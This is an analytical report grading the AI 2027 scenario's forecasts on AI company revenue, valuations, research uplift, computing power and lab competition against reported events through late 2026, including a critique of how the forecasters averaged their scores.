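| End of 2026 | $55 billion | $2.5 trillion |

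*Annualized revenue* is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so $18 billion means the company took in $1.5 billion in December. The *valuation* of a private company is the price investors pay for a small share of it, scaled up to the whole company. The $2.5 trillion figure comes from the authors' February 2026 grading. In a later discussion under the Second Thoughts post, Lifland read the scenario's figure for December 2026 as $3 trillion.

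### Revenue in 2025

OpenAI ended 2025 with annualized revenue of about $20 billion, according to the AI Futures Project, 11% more than AI 2027 predicted. The venture capital firm Madrona's *2026* gives the same figure. OpenAI had started the year at about $5.5 billion, so its revenue grew 3.6 times, compared with the predicted 3.3. Measured in doublings, revenue grew at 109% of the predicted pace. The AI Futures Project's own score for revenue was probably a little higher, at about 116%, because it gave revenue and valuation an average of 80% and valuation alone 44%.

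The prediction that revenues would triple covers AI companies in general, and there the scenario was much too cautious:

| Company | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5.5 billion | $20 billion | 3.6 times |
| Anthropic | $0.9 billion | $8–9 billion | 9–10 times |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $6.4 billion | $30.4 billion | 4.8 times |

The $6.4 billion leaves out xAI, which slightly exaggerates the combined growth. OpenAI and Anthropic alone grew about 4.5 times.

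AI Digest asked survey respondents to forecast the same combined figure. Their median forecast was $16 billion, too low by a factor of 1.9. About 40% of the shortfall came from the outdated starting figure the survey gave them, $4.7 billion, which was based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. The median forecast was 3.4 times that figure, and 3.4 times the correct figure of $6.4 billion would have been about $21.8 billion.

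Epoch AI also considered whether respondents had confused annualized revenue with revenue for the whole year, but few seem to have done so. Of the 33 who explained their forecasts, nine referred to annualized revenue and only two clearly meant the full year. Many assumed that revenue would keep doubling or tripling each year.

AI 2027 made much the same assumption. Tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, also far below $30.4 billion. Its $18 billion forecast looks so accurate because it was for the leading company, and the largest part of the surprise came from Anthropic, then in second place.

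### Revenue in 2026

Anthropic then overtook OpenAI. It reported annualized revenue of about $81 billion as of 31 October 2026 in a filing with the US securities regulator, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. Unnamed people gave that figure to the Wall Street Journal, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI's annualized revenue reportedly hovers at $50B*.

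If OpenBrain's revenue grows at a steady rate from $18 billion to $55 billion over 2026, it passes $46 billion at the end of October and $50 billion at the end of November. OpenAI is therefore almost exactly on schedule. Anthropic has about 1.8 times the predicted revenue and is roughly half a year ahead.

The scenario's definition of OpenBrain favors comparing it with Anthropic. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the scenario's supplement on computing power, based its revenue projection on OpenAI's past but meant it for whichever company was leading. If Google led, for example, only its revenue from AI would count. This rule was set in advance, which reduces the concern that choosing the best of several companies afterward would normally flatter a forecast, since one of them is likely to do unusually well. The less favorable choice of company also gives a near-perfect score.

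The two companies' revenues are not quite comparable. When a customer buys Anthropic's models through a cloud company such as Amazon, Anthropic counts the whole payment as revenue and treats Amazon's share as an expense. According to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, OpenAI counts only the part it keeps on some of its sales through cloud companies. This difference can't explain why Anthropic beat the target, because the cloud companies would have to keep 32% of all Anthropic's revenue, including revenue from sales they have no part in, to bring $81 billion down to $55 billion.

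The scenario shows no pause in growth, but growth may not last at either company. Anthropic warned in its filing that its growth could slow, according to Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (2026). *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI's latest quarter was running nearly 20% below its internal projections.

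### How $55 billion fits with $35 billion

A box of "key metrics" in AI 2027's late-2026 chapter puts OpenBrain's revenue at $35 billion, which seems to contradict the $55 billion. The smaller number is the total for the whole year, and the larger one is the December rate multiplied by twelve. For revenue that grows steadily from a rate of *a* to a rate of *b* over a year, the year's total is

(b − a) / ln(b / a) = (55 − 18) / ln(55 / 18) ≈ $33 billion.

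That is close enough to $35 billion for the two figures to describe the same company.

Dean's supplement is harder to reconcile. It predicts $45 billion in revenue for all of 2026 and an annualized rate of $50 billion at the end of the year. If a company's revenue about tripled each year, as Dean assumed, it would have to end 2026 at an annualized rate of roughly $75 billion to take in $45 billion that year. The most likely explanation is that the supplement mixes annualized revenue with yearly totals. A grader who compares a company's annualized revenue with the $35 billion, or its yearly total with the $55 billion, will get the wrong answer.

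Anthropic has also beaten the yearly figures. *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B* (Wheatley, 2026) reports revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% from the second quarter. Revenue for the two quarters totals about $28 billion. A fourth quarter at October's rate would add another $20 billion, bringing the total to about $48 billion before counting the first quarter.

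### Valuations

OpenAI was worth $300 billion when AI 2027 came out on 3 April 2025. The scenario had its leading company reach $500 billion in June, and OpenAI reached that valuation in October. June falls 59 to 88 days after publication, and October 181 to 211 days after. Dividing the predicted time by the actual time gives a pace between 0.28 (59 / 211) and 0.49 (88 / 181), depending on the exact days. The authors' score was 0.44.

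AI 2027 forecasts oddly uneven growth in OpenBrain's valuation, which rises from $300 billion to $500 billion in less than three months and then takes ten months to reach $1 trillion. If it had risen steadily from $300 billion to $1 trillion over the same year, it would have passed $500 billion in early September 2025, about a month before OpenAI did.

By the spring of 2026, OpenAI's official valuation was $852 billion, compared with the $1 trillion predicted for April. It had grown by a factor of 2.8 instead of 3.3, which is 0.87 times the predicted pace when measured in doublings. In the Second Thoughts discussion, Lifland called valuations "about on trend". According to another comment there, OpenAI and Anthropic were already valued at slightly above $1 trillion on unofficial markets. A reader preferred the companies' own figures, while Lifland trusted the markets more. The official figure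 is safer for grading because it is the price investors paid the company.

OpenAI's valuation then stopped rising. PitchBook's *OpenAI* (2026) still put it at $852 billion in July. The company had filed confidentially in June to go public. Advisers reportedly told its management that it could list in 2026 for less than $1 trillion or wait until 2027 to try for $1 trillion, and Altman refused to lower the target. FutureSearch now expects OpenAI to be worth $1.34 trillion after it lists, about 57% more than its current valuation.

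OpenAI's pace has dropped to 0.49, measured against the $2.5 trillion valuation predicted for the end of 2026. In December, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revenue Projection Reaches $105 Billion by 2027* (2026) included an unverified report that the company would seek money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, which is still only half the target. A private company's official valuation usually changes only when someone buys shares, so it can stay the same for months and then jump. It is therefore a poor measure of pace over short periods, both when the authors scored it at 0.44 and when it was nearly on schedule.

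Anthropic could come closer to the forecast valuation, depending on how investors price its growth. It was worth $380 billion early in 2026, or 27.1 times its annualized revenue at the time, according to PitchBook's *Ranking the AI Giants* (2026). At the same multiple, revenue of $81 billion would imply a valuation of about $2.2 trillion. The scenario's figures for the end of 2026 imply a multiple of 45, while OpenAI's current valuation is about 17 times its revenue. AI 2027 was right about OpenAI's revenue but far too high on its valuation relative to that revenue.

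### Why revenue outran the benchmarks

Revenue has no maximum, unlike a score on SWE-bench Verified, and a small gain in reliability can make a product much more valuable. Suppose a successful task is worth $50 to a customer and a failed one wastes $50 of the customer's time. An agent that succeeds 55% of the time is worth $5 per task on average (0.55 × 50 − 0.45 × 50). At 65% it is worth $15 per task, so a ten-point gain triples its value.

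Revenue can also grow while the models and their benchmark scores stay the same, because customers take time to find uses for existing models. The AI Futures Project named two other causes of such growth in its August 2026 update. A company can use more of its chips to serve customers and fewer to train new models, and it can earn a higher margin on each sale.

Kokotajlo nevertheless considers revenue "pretty directly related to real-world AI capabilities". There is a good argument for this, since companies can train a model to do well on a test more easily than they can get customers to keep paying. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has written that models become more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the slower rate people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI thought the survey mostly supported Patel's view, with revenue as a possible exception,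 since even these optimistic respondents had underestimated it.

Low prices may explain some of that growth. *Comments on "AI 2027"*, a critique of the scenario, called the pace of spending on AI research unsustainable, and FutureSearch expects OpenAI to lose about $64 billion in 2026 under standard accounting rules. Customers who buy at a loss-making price might not be willing to pay the full cost. This objection is weaker for Anthropic's figures, because the company told investors that it made an adjusted profit in the third quarter, on revenue of $16.8 billion (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*). Adjusted profits leave out some costs, but discounts alone are unlikely to explain sales on that scale.

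Total revenue also doesn't show what customers are buying. FutureSearch, which worked on the scenario's revenue path, calculated that OpenAI could reach $100 billion in annualized revenue by mid-2027 only if agents supplied two-thirds of it. Yet OpenAI met the scenario's revenue target for 2025 even though ChatGPT agent had lost most of its users. Anthropic's growth fits the scenario better because its coding agent contributed to it. FutureSearch now expects OpenAI to reach $95 billion by mid-2027, slightly less than the $100 billion it had thought possible only with a huge agent business.

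Over a few months, a company's models can improve without its revenue rising. OpenAI released better models on 17 November 2026, yet its annualized revenue at the end of the month was about the same as in September. A billing mistake had given most users of the new models a discount, so the company earned less from the same amount of use.

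## The forecasts for research speed-up, computing power and the leading company's advantage

AI 2027's later chapters depend more on how much AI speeds up AI companies' own research than on what those companies earn. At the end of 2025, that speed-up was well below the scenario's forecast. The leading company had most of the predicted computing power, but it probably hadn't done a training run of the predicted size, and its lead over its rivals was much smaller than predicted.

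### Uplift to coding and uplift to research

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain improves its algorithms 50% faster in early 2026 than it could without AI, an uplift of 1.5. The figure includes the time experiments take to run as well as the time people spend thinking and coding. It covers only algorithmic progress. The authors attribute about half of AI progress to better algorithms and the other half to more computing power. Uplift reaches 1.9 by the end of 2026, and in January 2027 Agent-2 triples the pace of research.

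Coding uplift is a narrower measure than research speed-up, and usually larger. Suppose a researcher spends 40% of the week writing code and 60% reading, choosing experiments and interpreting results. If AI doubles the speed of coding, the same work takes 60% + 20% = 80% of a week, so the researcher works 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 times as fast. Even if AI made coding instantaneous, the researcher would work only 1 / 0.6, or about 1.67, times as fast.

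Research as a whole speeds up even less, because experiments need chips, and working faster doesn't give researchers more chips. If progress grows with the square root of researchers' labor, a labor uplift of 1.25 gives a research uplift of √1.25, about 1.12. With these invented numbers, instantaneous coding would give a research uplift of about 1.29, so reaching 1.5 would take an AI that helps with much more than coding. The calculation slightly underestimates the uplift, since researchers can switch to work that AI makes quick, such as analyses they would otherwise have skipped.

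### METR's trials with open-source developers

The best evidence on how AI affected coding speed in early 2025 is METR's randomized trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers, who brought 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for five years on average. A simulated coin flip decided whether a developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

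The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, which is an uplift of about 0.84. They had expected to take 24% less time, and afterward they still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted a cut of almost 40%.

Screen recordings showed that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, then waiting for and checking the AI's answers. This may explain why they took longer. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

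The setting favored people over AI, because the developers knew their projects very well and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Becker and colleagues warned that AI might well save time on small new projects or unfamiliar code. The confidence interval was also wide, with tasks taking from 2% to 39% longer with AI. The trial is therefore good evidence that developers can badly misjudge how much AI speeds them up, but weaker evidence about how much it speeds up work at an AI company.

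METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. METR (2026) reported that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, which correspond to speed-up factors of about 1.22 and 1.04. Both confidence intervals include zero change.

The second trial probably underestimated the uplift from AI because many developers no longer wanted to work without it. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks for which the coin flip ruled out AI. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most.

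METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people, and developers who ran several agents at once struggled to report how long each task had taken. METR thought AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

### What Anthropic's staff reported

Anthropic's surveys of its own staff are closer to the scenario's subject, because these people build AI and use the newest models. But the surveys record opinions, not measured times:

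| Survey | Who answered | Reported factor |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | 1.5 (average) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Heavy users of Claude Code | 1.25 (median) |
| Latest survey cited in the February 2026 grading | Technical staff | 2 (median) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, early 2026 | 16 employees | 2.5 (average) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Employees | 4 (geometric mean) |

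According to Anthropic (2025), respondents to the August survey said they used Claude in 59% of their work and were 50% more productive because of it, compared with 28% and 20% a year earlier. More than half said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work.

Anthropic listed several likely biases. The answers weren't anonymous, keen users were more likely to respond, and people had to remember how productive they had been a year before. The developers in METR's study believed their uplift was 1.25 when it was actually 0.84. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same proportion, their 1.5 would fall to about 1.0, which means no uplift.

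That is probably too harsh. Anthropic's staff chose which tasks to give Claude, and the number of code changes accepted per engineer per day rose by 67% when the company adopted Claude Code. But this count is an imperfect check, because engineers can split the same work into more changes.

Some of the extra output is also less valuable than the rest. Respondents estimated that they wouldn't have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without Claude. For this reason, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI, as well as how much faster they worked. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build an interactive dashboard in one hour instead of ten. The speed-up is tenfold, but the gain in value may be small if the researcher would never have spent ten hours on it.

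The surveys are hard to compare over time. The reported factor fell from 1.5 in August 2025 to 1.25 in September, even though the model was newer and the respondents were heavier users. The result evidently depends a lot on who is asked, what they are asked and which average is used. A reader of the AI Futures Project's grading also pointed out that individual answers for Opus 4.6 ranged from a 30% speed-up to a 700% one.

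The AI Futures Project accepts that Anthropic's staff probably exaggerate, but argues that a constant bias would not change the trend. The reported gain (uplift minus one) rose from 0.25 in September to 3 in April, which is more than three doublings. The point about bias is fair, but the first figure is a median among heavy users and the second is a geometric mean from a different survey. The trend therefore deserves more caution than the project gives it, especially since the project now extrapolates coding uplift to forecast when AI will automate coding.

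The factor of 4 is hard to believe if taken literally. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests it could mean that Anthropic would be equally happy if its technical employees had no AI but did four hours' work in every hour. The post's author would radically shorten their timelines if that were true. Kokotajlo estimated coding uplift in August 2026 at 2, half of what the staff reported. Greenblatt privately put the uplift to all AI research labor at 1.7. The square-root rule from the earlier example converts that to a research uplift of about 1.3, still below what AI 2027 predicted for early 2026.

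### Why the uplift forecast scored so badly

METR's first trial, published after AI 2027, prompted the authors to revise their estimates of uplift. By the revised estimates, uplift didn't reach the level they had originally assumed for the start of 2025 until the end of that year, which is why they called the poor grade arguably too harsh.

An invented example shows how much the measured pace depends on the correction. Suppose a forecast had uplift rising from 1.10 to 1.40 over a year, and later evidence suggests that it really rose from 1.03 to 1.10. Measured from the original starting value, uplift has not risen, so the pace is zero. Measured from the corrected value, it has covered 0.07 of the 0.37 needed to reach the target, so the pace is 0.19. If progress is instead counted in doublings of the gain above 1, the pace is 0.87, because the gain was forecast to quadruple and it more than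 tripled.

The delay is easier to interpret here than any of these paces. If uplift reached its assumed early-2025 level only at the end of the year, the world was roughly nine months behind the scenario. That delay matters for predicting when AI research will accelerate, because it came from overestimating how useful AI already was. But if the gain keeps doubling as fast as the scenario expected, the delay will stay at about nine months.

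One reader of the grading was puzzled that uplift scored so poorly when time horizons were on schedule. Part of the reason may be that programmers need more from an AI than code that passes automatic tests. Becker and colleagues had preliminary evidence that agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core code for a task correctly on their own, but left out documentation and important tests or ignored the project's style rules. Someone has to fix these problems before the project can use the code.

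### Chips, power and spending

The AI Futures Project put most of its computing forecasts for 2025 in footnotes. In the scenario, OpenBrain's datacenters have the computing power of 2.5 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that AI companies commonly used in 2024. The datacenters have cost $100 billion so far and draw 2 gigawatts. Over the year, total spending on datacenters reaches $400 billion, and AI's power use in the United States grows by more than 5 gigawatts.

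The best independent estimates of what OpenAI had are in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They can be set beside the scenario and its computing supplement:

| Measure | Forecast for the leading company | Estimate for OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power, end of 2025 | 2.5 million H100-equivalents | 1.74 million |
| Electrical power, end of 2025 | 2 gigawatts | 1.9 gigawatts |
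| Spending on computing, 2025 | $16 billion | about $17 billion |
| Spending on computing, 2026 | $40 billion | about $50 billion (committed) |

The chip forecast was too high, since it exceeded even the top of Epoch AI's 90% range, 2.19 million. OpenAI's computing power grew about 4.5-fold during 2025, but it needed to grow 6.5-fold to reach the target. Measured in doublings, it grew at 0.81 times the predicted pace.

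OpenAI nearly reached the power target with far fewer chips because its fleet was less efficient than the scenario assumed. It used about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with 0.8 in the scenario. The chip count is less certain than the power figure because OpenAI disclosed its power capacity, and Epoch AI estimated the number of chips from that. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that H100-equivalents compare each chip's advertised speed at 8-bit arithmetic with the H100's, so the estimate depends on assumptions about which chips OpenAI rented.

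The $400 billion forecast was fairly safe. Dean listed the 2025 spending plans that five companies had already announced: $100 billion at Amazon, $80 billion at Microsoft, $75 billion at Google, $65 billion at Meta and about $30 billion at xAI. These add up to $350 billion, though not all of it was for AI. To reach $400 billion, everyone else in the world had to spend only about $50 billion more.

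The 5-gigawatt forecast is also plausible. OpenAI alone added 1.3 gigawatts in 2025, which would be about a quarter of the forecast amount if all of it was in the United States. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of the year, and that much of the world's AI computing power did not belong to any of the top labs. Seven of the AI Futures Project's 15 numerical predictions for 2025 concern computing. The project graded the growth in computing as "mostly on pace", with the largest training run as a possible exception.

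### The largest training run

In the scenario, OpenBrain has released Agent-0 by late 2025, after training it with 10²⁷ operations, 50 times as many as GPT-4 needed. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that no leading company did a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. It considers this guess extremely uncertain because the companies reveal so little.

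Dean had estimated the size of OpenAI's largest run in 2024. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second at 30% efficiency for four months (about 10⁷ seconds), completes

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 × 10⁷ = 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

If that run produced GPT-4.5, the largest run completed by the end of 2025 was about a third the size of Agent-0's. Runs near that size were new, and the first model that Epoch AI estimates used more than 10²⁶ operations, xAI's Grok-3, was also released in February 2025.

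OpenAI had enough chips for a larger training run. At the same efficiency, all the chips it had at the end of 2025 could have performed 10²⁷ operations in about 22 days, but it needed them for other work. According to Epoch AI, about half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025 went to serving users. In 2024, most of its research and development computing power went to experiments and other research, not to the final training of models.

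Dean had assumed a very different division, with 40% of all computing power going to training runs and about 5% to research experiments. This may explain much of the forecast's error. OpenAI could also improve its products by continuing to train an existing model, which took less computing power than training a new one. According to an analysis quoted by the AI Futures Project, OpenAI had not completed a full-scale initial training run for a new, widely deployed frontier model since GPT-4o in May 2024.

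If these guesses are right, the models of 2025 came close to AI 2027's forecast for computer use without the giant training run that was supposed to come first. The missing run is then stronger evidence that the scenario was wrong about how progress would happen than that it was wrong about how fast.

### The lead over other companies

AI 2027 puts OpenBrain's competitors three to nine months behind it. The AI Futures Project later estimated the real lead among top American companies at zero to two months. The two ranges don't overlap, so the forecast was clearly wrong, as Harms had predicted in April 2025.

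Even "zero to two months" may suggest too much of a lead. A reader objected that different companies were ahead in different areas and that the authors hadn't said which one they considered the leader. There was no clear leader in computing power either. Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025 are 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI and 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, with largely overlapping ranges.

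The forecast about China was much more accurate. In the scenario, the best Chinese company is about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project cited an analysis that put the real gap at about seven months.

The small gap between American companies can't be expressed as a pace of progress, but it affects the scenario's plot. Late in 2027, OpenBrain's managers and the US government debate whether to stop using a dangerous model, and the rival they worry about is DeepCent, which is two months behind. If several American companies were as close as DeepCent, one company's decision to stop would achieve much less unless the others agreed to stop too.

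### Internal and released models

In 2025, companies seem to have released their best models about a month after they had them, sooner than OpenBrain releases Agent-1. In a footnote to its early-2026 chapter, AI 2027 predicts that the gap between what companies have and what the public can use will start to widen.

That prediction has done better. According to the AI Futures Project, Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026 and announced it six weeks later, on 7 April. Only about 40 organizations got access at that point. The August 2026 grading therefore estimated uplift separately for internal and public models.

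According to the same footnote, the gap opens in the scenario because OpenBrain's models are best at AI research, and the company calls that skill dangerous and gives this as a reason not to tell the public about it.

In the scenario, OpenBrain decides in January 2027 not to release Agent-2. It cites the model's dangers but mainly wants to use the model for its own research, and China still steals it the next month. Anthropic's actual restriction of access to Mythos Preview came nine months before the date of OpenBrain's decision.

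## Combining the scores into one pace of progress

Revenue in 2025 slightly beat AI 2027's forecast, while the largest training run may not have grown at all. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged results as different as these to estimate the overall pace of progress relative to the scenario. In February 2026 they estimated about 65% of the predicted pace, and in August they estimated 70% to 90%. Both estimates depend heavily on which predictions they included and how much weight they gave each one.

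### The grading of February 2026

Lifland and Kokotajlo published their first grading on 12 February 2026 and counted only what had happened by the end of 2025. This excluded Claude Opus 4.6, which had just come out, though they doubted including it would have changed the result much.

The AI Futures Project uses grading to forecast. It writes a detailed scenario, waits, checks whether events are roughly following it, and then moves the expected dates earlier or later to match the speed observed.

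The grading covers 15 numerical predictions, which fall into about five groups:

| Group | Pace by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Time horizon | 104% or 66%, depending on the curve |
| Revenue and valuation | 80% |
| Benchmarks | about 52% (OSWorld 84%, SWE-bench Verified 19%) |
| Research uplift | 17% |
| Computing power | "mostly on pace" |

The benchmark scores are calculated from CoACT-1's result on the revised OSWorld and the authors' starting value for SWE-bench Verified. The other figures come from the authors.

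The 17% for uplift means that uplift had covered 17% of the predicted rise, counting from the authors' original estimate for April 2025, which they now consider too high. It doesn't mean that AI sped up research by only 17% as much as AI 2027 predicted.

### Why the average could be 65%, 75% or 84%

Lifland and Kokotajlo first combined the predictions within each category and then combined the categories. This gave 58% to 66%, depending on whether they used means or medians, so their headline figure of 65% is near the top of the range. When they combined the 15 predictions directly, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%.

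The difference comes from computing power, which accounts for seven of the 15 predictions. It makes up 47% of a direct average but only a fifth of an average over five equal categories. The published mean also gives a rough idea of how the rest did. If the seven computing predictions averaged 90%, the other eight averaged

(15 × 75% − 7 × 90%) / 8 ≈ 62%.

If the computing predictions averaged 100%, the others averaged 53%. The median was 84%, so progress on at least eight of the 15 predictions was at least 84% as fast as forecast. Most predictions were therefore fairly close, and a few large misses pulled the mean down.

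The authors justified their choice in a footnote, saying that most of their uncertainty about timelines concerns how capable an AI a given amount of computing power will produce, and that they can track capabilities directly. This is a good reason, because companies buy computing power to get better AI, and a forecast can be right about how many chips they buy but wrong about how capable the resulting AI is. The seven predictions also overlap, since a company that buys more chips spends more and uses more electricity. Counting them separately therefore gives credit several times for one correct judgment.

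Averaging by category gives uplift as much weight as all seven computing predictions together, even though nobody can observe uplift directly and its score depends on a starting value that the authors have since abandoned. With five equal categories, raising the uplift score from 17% to 80% would add almost 13 points to the mean.

The choice between the two time-horizon curves matters almost as much. If the five groups count equally and computing power scores 90%, a time-horizon score of 66% gives a mean of 61% and a median of 66%, both inside the published range. A score of 104% gives a mean of 69% and a median of 80%, both outside it. The headline result therefore probably includes the lower score, which is for the curve with the coding error, but this reconstruction is too rough to be sure.

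Averaging by category is the better choice, and it doesn't seem to have been chosen to favor the scenario, since the rejected alternative would have raised the score by about ten points or more. But the single figure of 65% looks more precise than it is, because reasonable graders could get anything from the high fifties to the low eighties from the same 15 results. One reader who had reviewed the scenario the previous November would have guessed 75% to 80%.

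### The grading of August 2026

On 16 August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead, a colleague at the AI Futures Project, published a new assessment. They put the pace at "roughly 70-90%", depending on which metrics they included and how they combined them. Kokotajlo used 75% for his own calculations.

They had changed the list of predictions. They dropped the mid-2025 benchmark forecasts and the late-2025 computing forecasts as out of date, and skipped the forecast for the computing budget of DeepCent, the scenario's leading Chinese company, because they had too little data. They also estimated uplift separately for public and internal models instead of using one figure for both.

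The largest error was in public salience, or how much attention the public pays to AI. The survey used to measure it showed no increase, but AI seemed to the authors much more prominent than a year before, so they wondered whether they had chosen the wrong measure.

A reader objected that people who work on AI mostly meet others who are excited or worried about it, and so get a distorted picture. One author conceded that outsiders should trust the survey over the team's impressions. The same author passed on a suggestion to leave salience out of the pace, since AI doesn't improve faster or slower because the public has noticed it. Salience belongs in a grade for the scenario as a whole, but including it in an estimate of technical progress makes that progress look slower than it is.

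The team also graded the chapters about the first half of 2026. They considered the early-2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", very accurate and the mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", more of a miss. In that chapter, the Chinese government brings the country's AI projects together and makes computing power a high priority. The team members aren't experts on China, but they thought they would probably have heard if this had happened. In April, FutureSearch had similarly taken the lack of news from China as evidence against the major role the scenario gives the country.

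OpenBrain's security was another problem. In the scenario, it can by then keep out organized cybercriminals and disgruntled employees, a standard called SL3. The AI Futures Project doubted that Anthropic or OpenAI deserved this rating, because neither was yet secure against its own AI agents. The companies might do better on a narrower test that covers only theft of the models.

The China chapter is hard to score under the four-step method. If China's government centralizes AI development in 2027, it will have done so a year later than predicted, which is consistent with events following the scenario at a slower pace. If it never does, events have diverged from the scenario, and no pace describes the difference. The same problem applies to OpenBrain's lead over its American rivals, which was much larger than any real company's. The authors judged in August that things were still "roughly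 on track", but they have no rule for how many such departures would change that verdict.

### How much of the rise was real

Dropping SWE-bench Verified certainly helped raise the pace from 65%, so readers may suspect that the rise came from removing failed predictions. In the direct average of 15 predictions, removing the two benchmark forecasts raises the mean from 75% to about 79% with no change in actual AI progress.

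But the authors also removed computing forecasts that had done well. Removing all seven computing forecasts as well, which averaged 90%, lowers the mean of the remaining six to about 65%. The average by category changes similarly. In the rough reconstruction that gave 61%, removing the benchmarks raises the mean to 63%, and removing computing power as well lowers it to 54%. Adding public salience, which had the worst score, would have lowered it further.

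So the deletions alone can't explain the rise. The other possible causes are better results on the remaining metrics, the new predictions for 2026, and the separate estimates of uplift, but it isn't possible to say exactly how much each contributed. In the reconstruction, switching the time-horizon score from the faulty curve to the correct one would also have added about eight points, again without any change in actual AI progress.

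Independent evidence indicates that progress sped up in some respects. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's valuation nearly caught up with the scenario's prediction after growing at less than half the predicted pace. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that coding agents had improved faster over the previous three to five months than the team expected. Claude Code's annualized revenue was above $2.5 billion by early February, five times the figure from the previous September.

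Time horizons are evidence in the other direction, since they fell further behind the scenario during 2026.

The two headline figures together imply a large change in speed. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the nine months from April to December 2025 covered about 5.9 months of the scenario. At an overall pace of 75%, the 16.5 months to mid-August 2026 covered about 12.4. The difference, 6.5 months of the scenario, took place in 7.5 months of real time:

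| Overall pace in August 2026 | Implied pace from January to mid-August 2026 |
|---|---|
| 70% | 76% |
| 75% | 87% |
| 80% | 98% |
| 90% | 120% |

At the upper end, progress in 2026 would have been faster than in the scenario, which is hard to believe given the time-horizon results. Progress probably did accelerate somewhat, but subtracting 65 from 75 or 80 is a poor way to measure it. A better test would score the same list at both dates. As of late November 2026, the AI Futures Project had not published a third grading.

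### An outside count

*AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* (2026), which the tracker's maintainer published in April between the two official gradings, lists 14 of the 53 predictions as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule and 10 as on track. These 27 predictions make up 51% of the total.

The maintainer called this result "directionally in line" with the authors' 65%, but the tracker counts how many predictions are doing well, while the authors estimate how fast events are moving. If every prediction in a scenario came true one month late, a strict count on the day of each deadline would give 0%, even though the pace might be 90% or more. The agreement could also be accidental, because one of the scores includes nine predictions that nobody can test yet.

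AI agents collect the tracker's evidence every week, and the maintainer approves each status change. Each prediction has its own page, which lists the evidence for and against it and explains what would change the verdict. This makes individual verdicts easier to dispute than an average.

The tracker is less independent than it first appears. Its maintainer, who works on AI transformation in Hamburg, has no connection with the scenario's authors but uses their published grading as one reference point when setting statuses. The maintainer was also impressed by the scenario from the beginning and hopes the tracker will create a sense of urgency about safety. Even so, the maintainer concluded that most predictions about capabilities were behind schedule, and later narrowed this to a few, above all the claim that AI multiplies the speed of AI research, for which there was still no clean public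 demonstration.

An outside grader has plenty of room to be generous when scoring descriptive predictions. For example, in AI 2027 the US Department of Defense quietly starts contracting directly with OpenBrain in early 2026, and in May 2027 the project sidelines or dismisses people sympathetic to AI safety. In reality, Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In February 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused some of the Pentagon's terms, and a federal judge blocked the decision.

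FutureSearch saw an unnerving parallel, because officials in both the scenario and real life treated a commitment to safety as disloyalty. The tracker's maintainer rated relations between the Pentagon and AI companies as ahead of the scenario's schedule. A stricter grader could call this a different event, because the scenario predicted a purge of individuals inside a favored company, not a public fight between the government and an entire company. FutureSearch's forecaster admitted that nobody can measure how many of a story's details were right or how close they came.

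### When forecasters grade themselves

Lifland and Kokotajlo chose the predictions, the starting values, the estimates of uplift and the averaging method. Each choice could have favored their own forecast, even unintentionally.

In February they mostly made choices that counted against their own predictions. They used the higher starting value for SWE-bench Verified, kept an uplift comparison they considered arguably unfair, and preferred the lower average. They also published their scores in a spreadsheet so that others could recalculate the result. The August grading is more open to criticism because they changed the list of predictions after they knew how the old ones had turned out.

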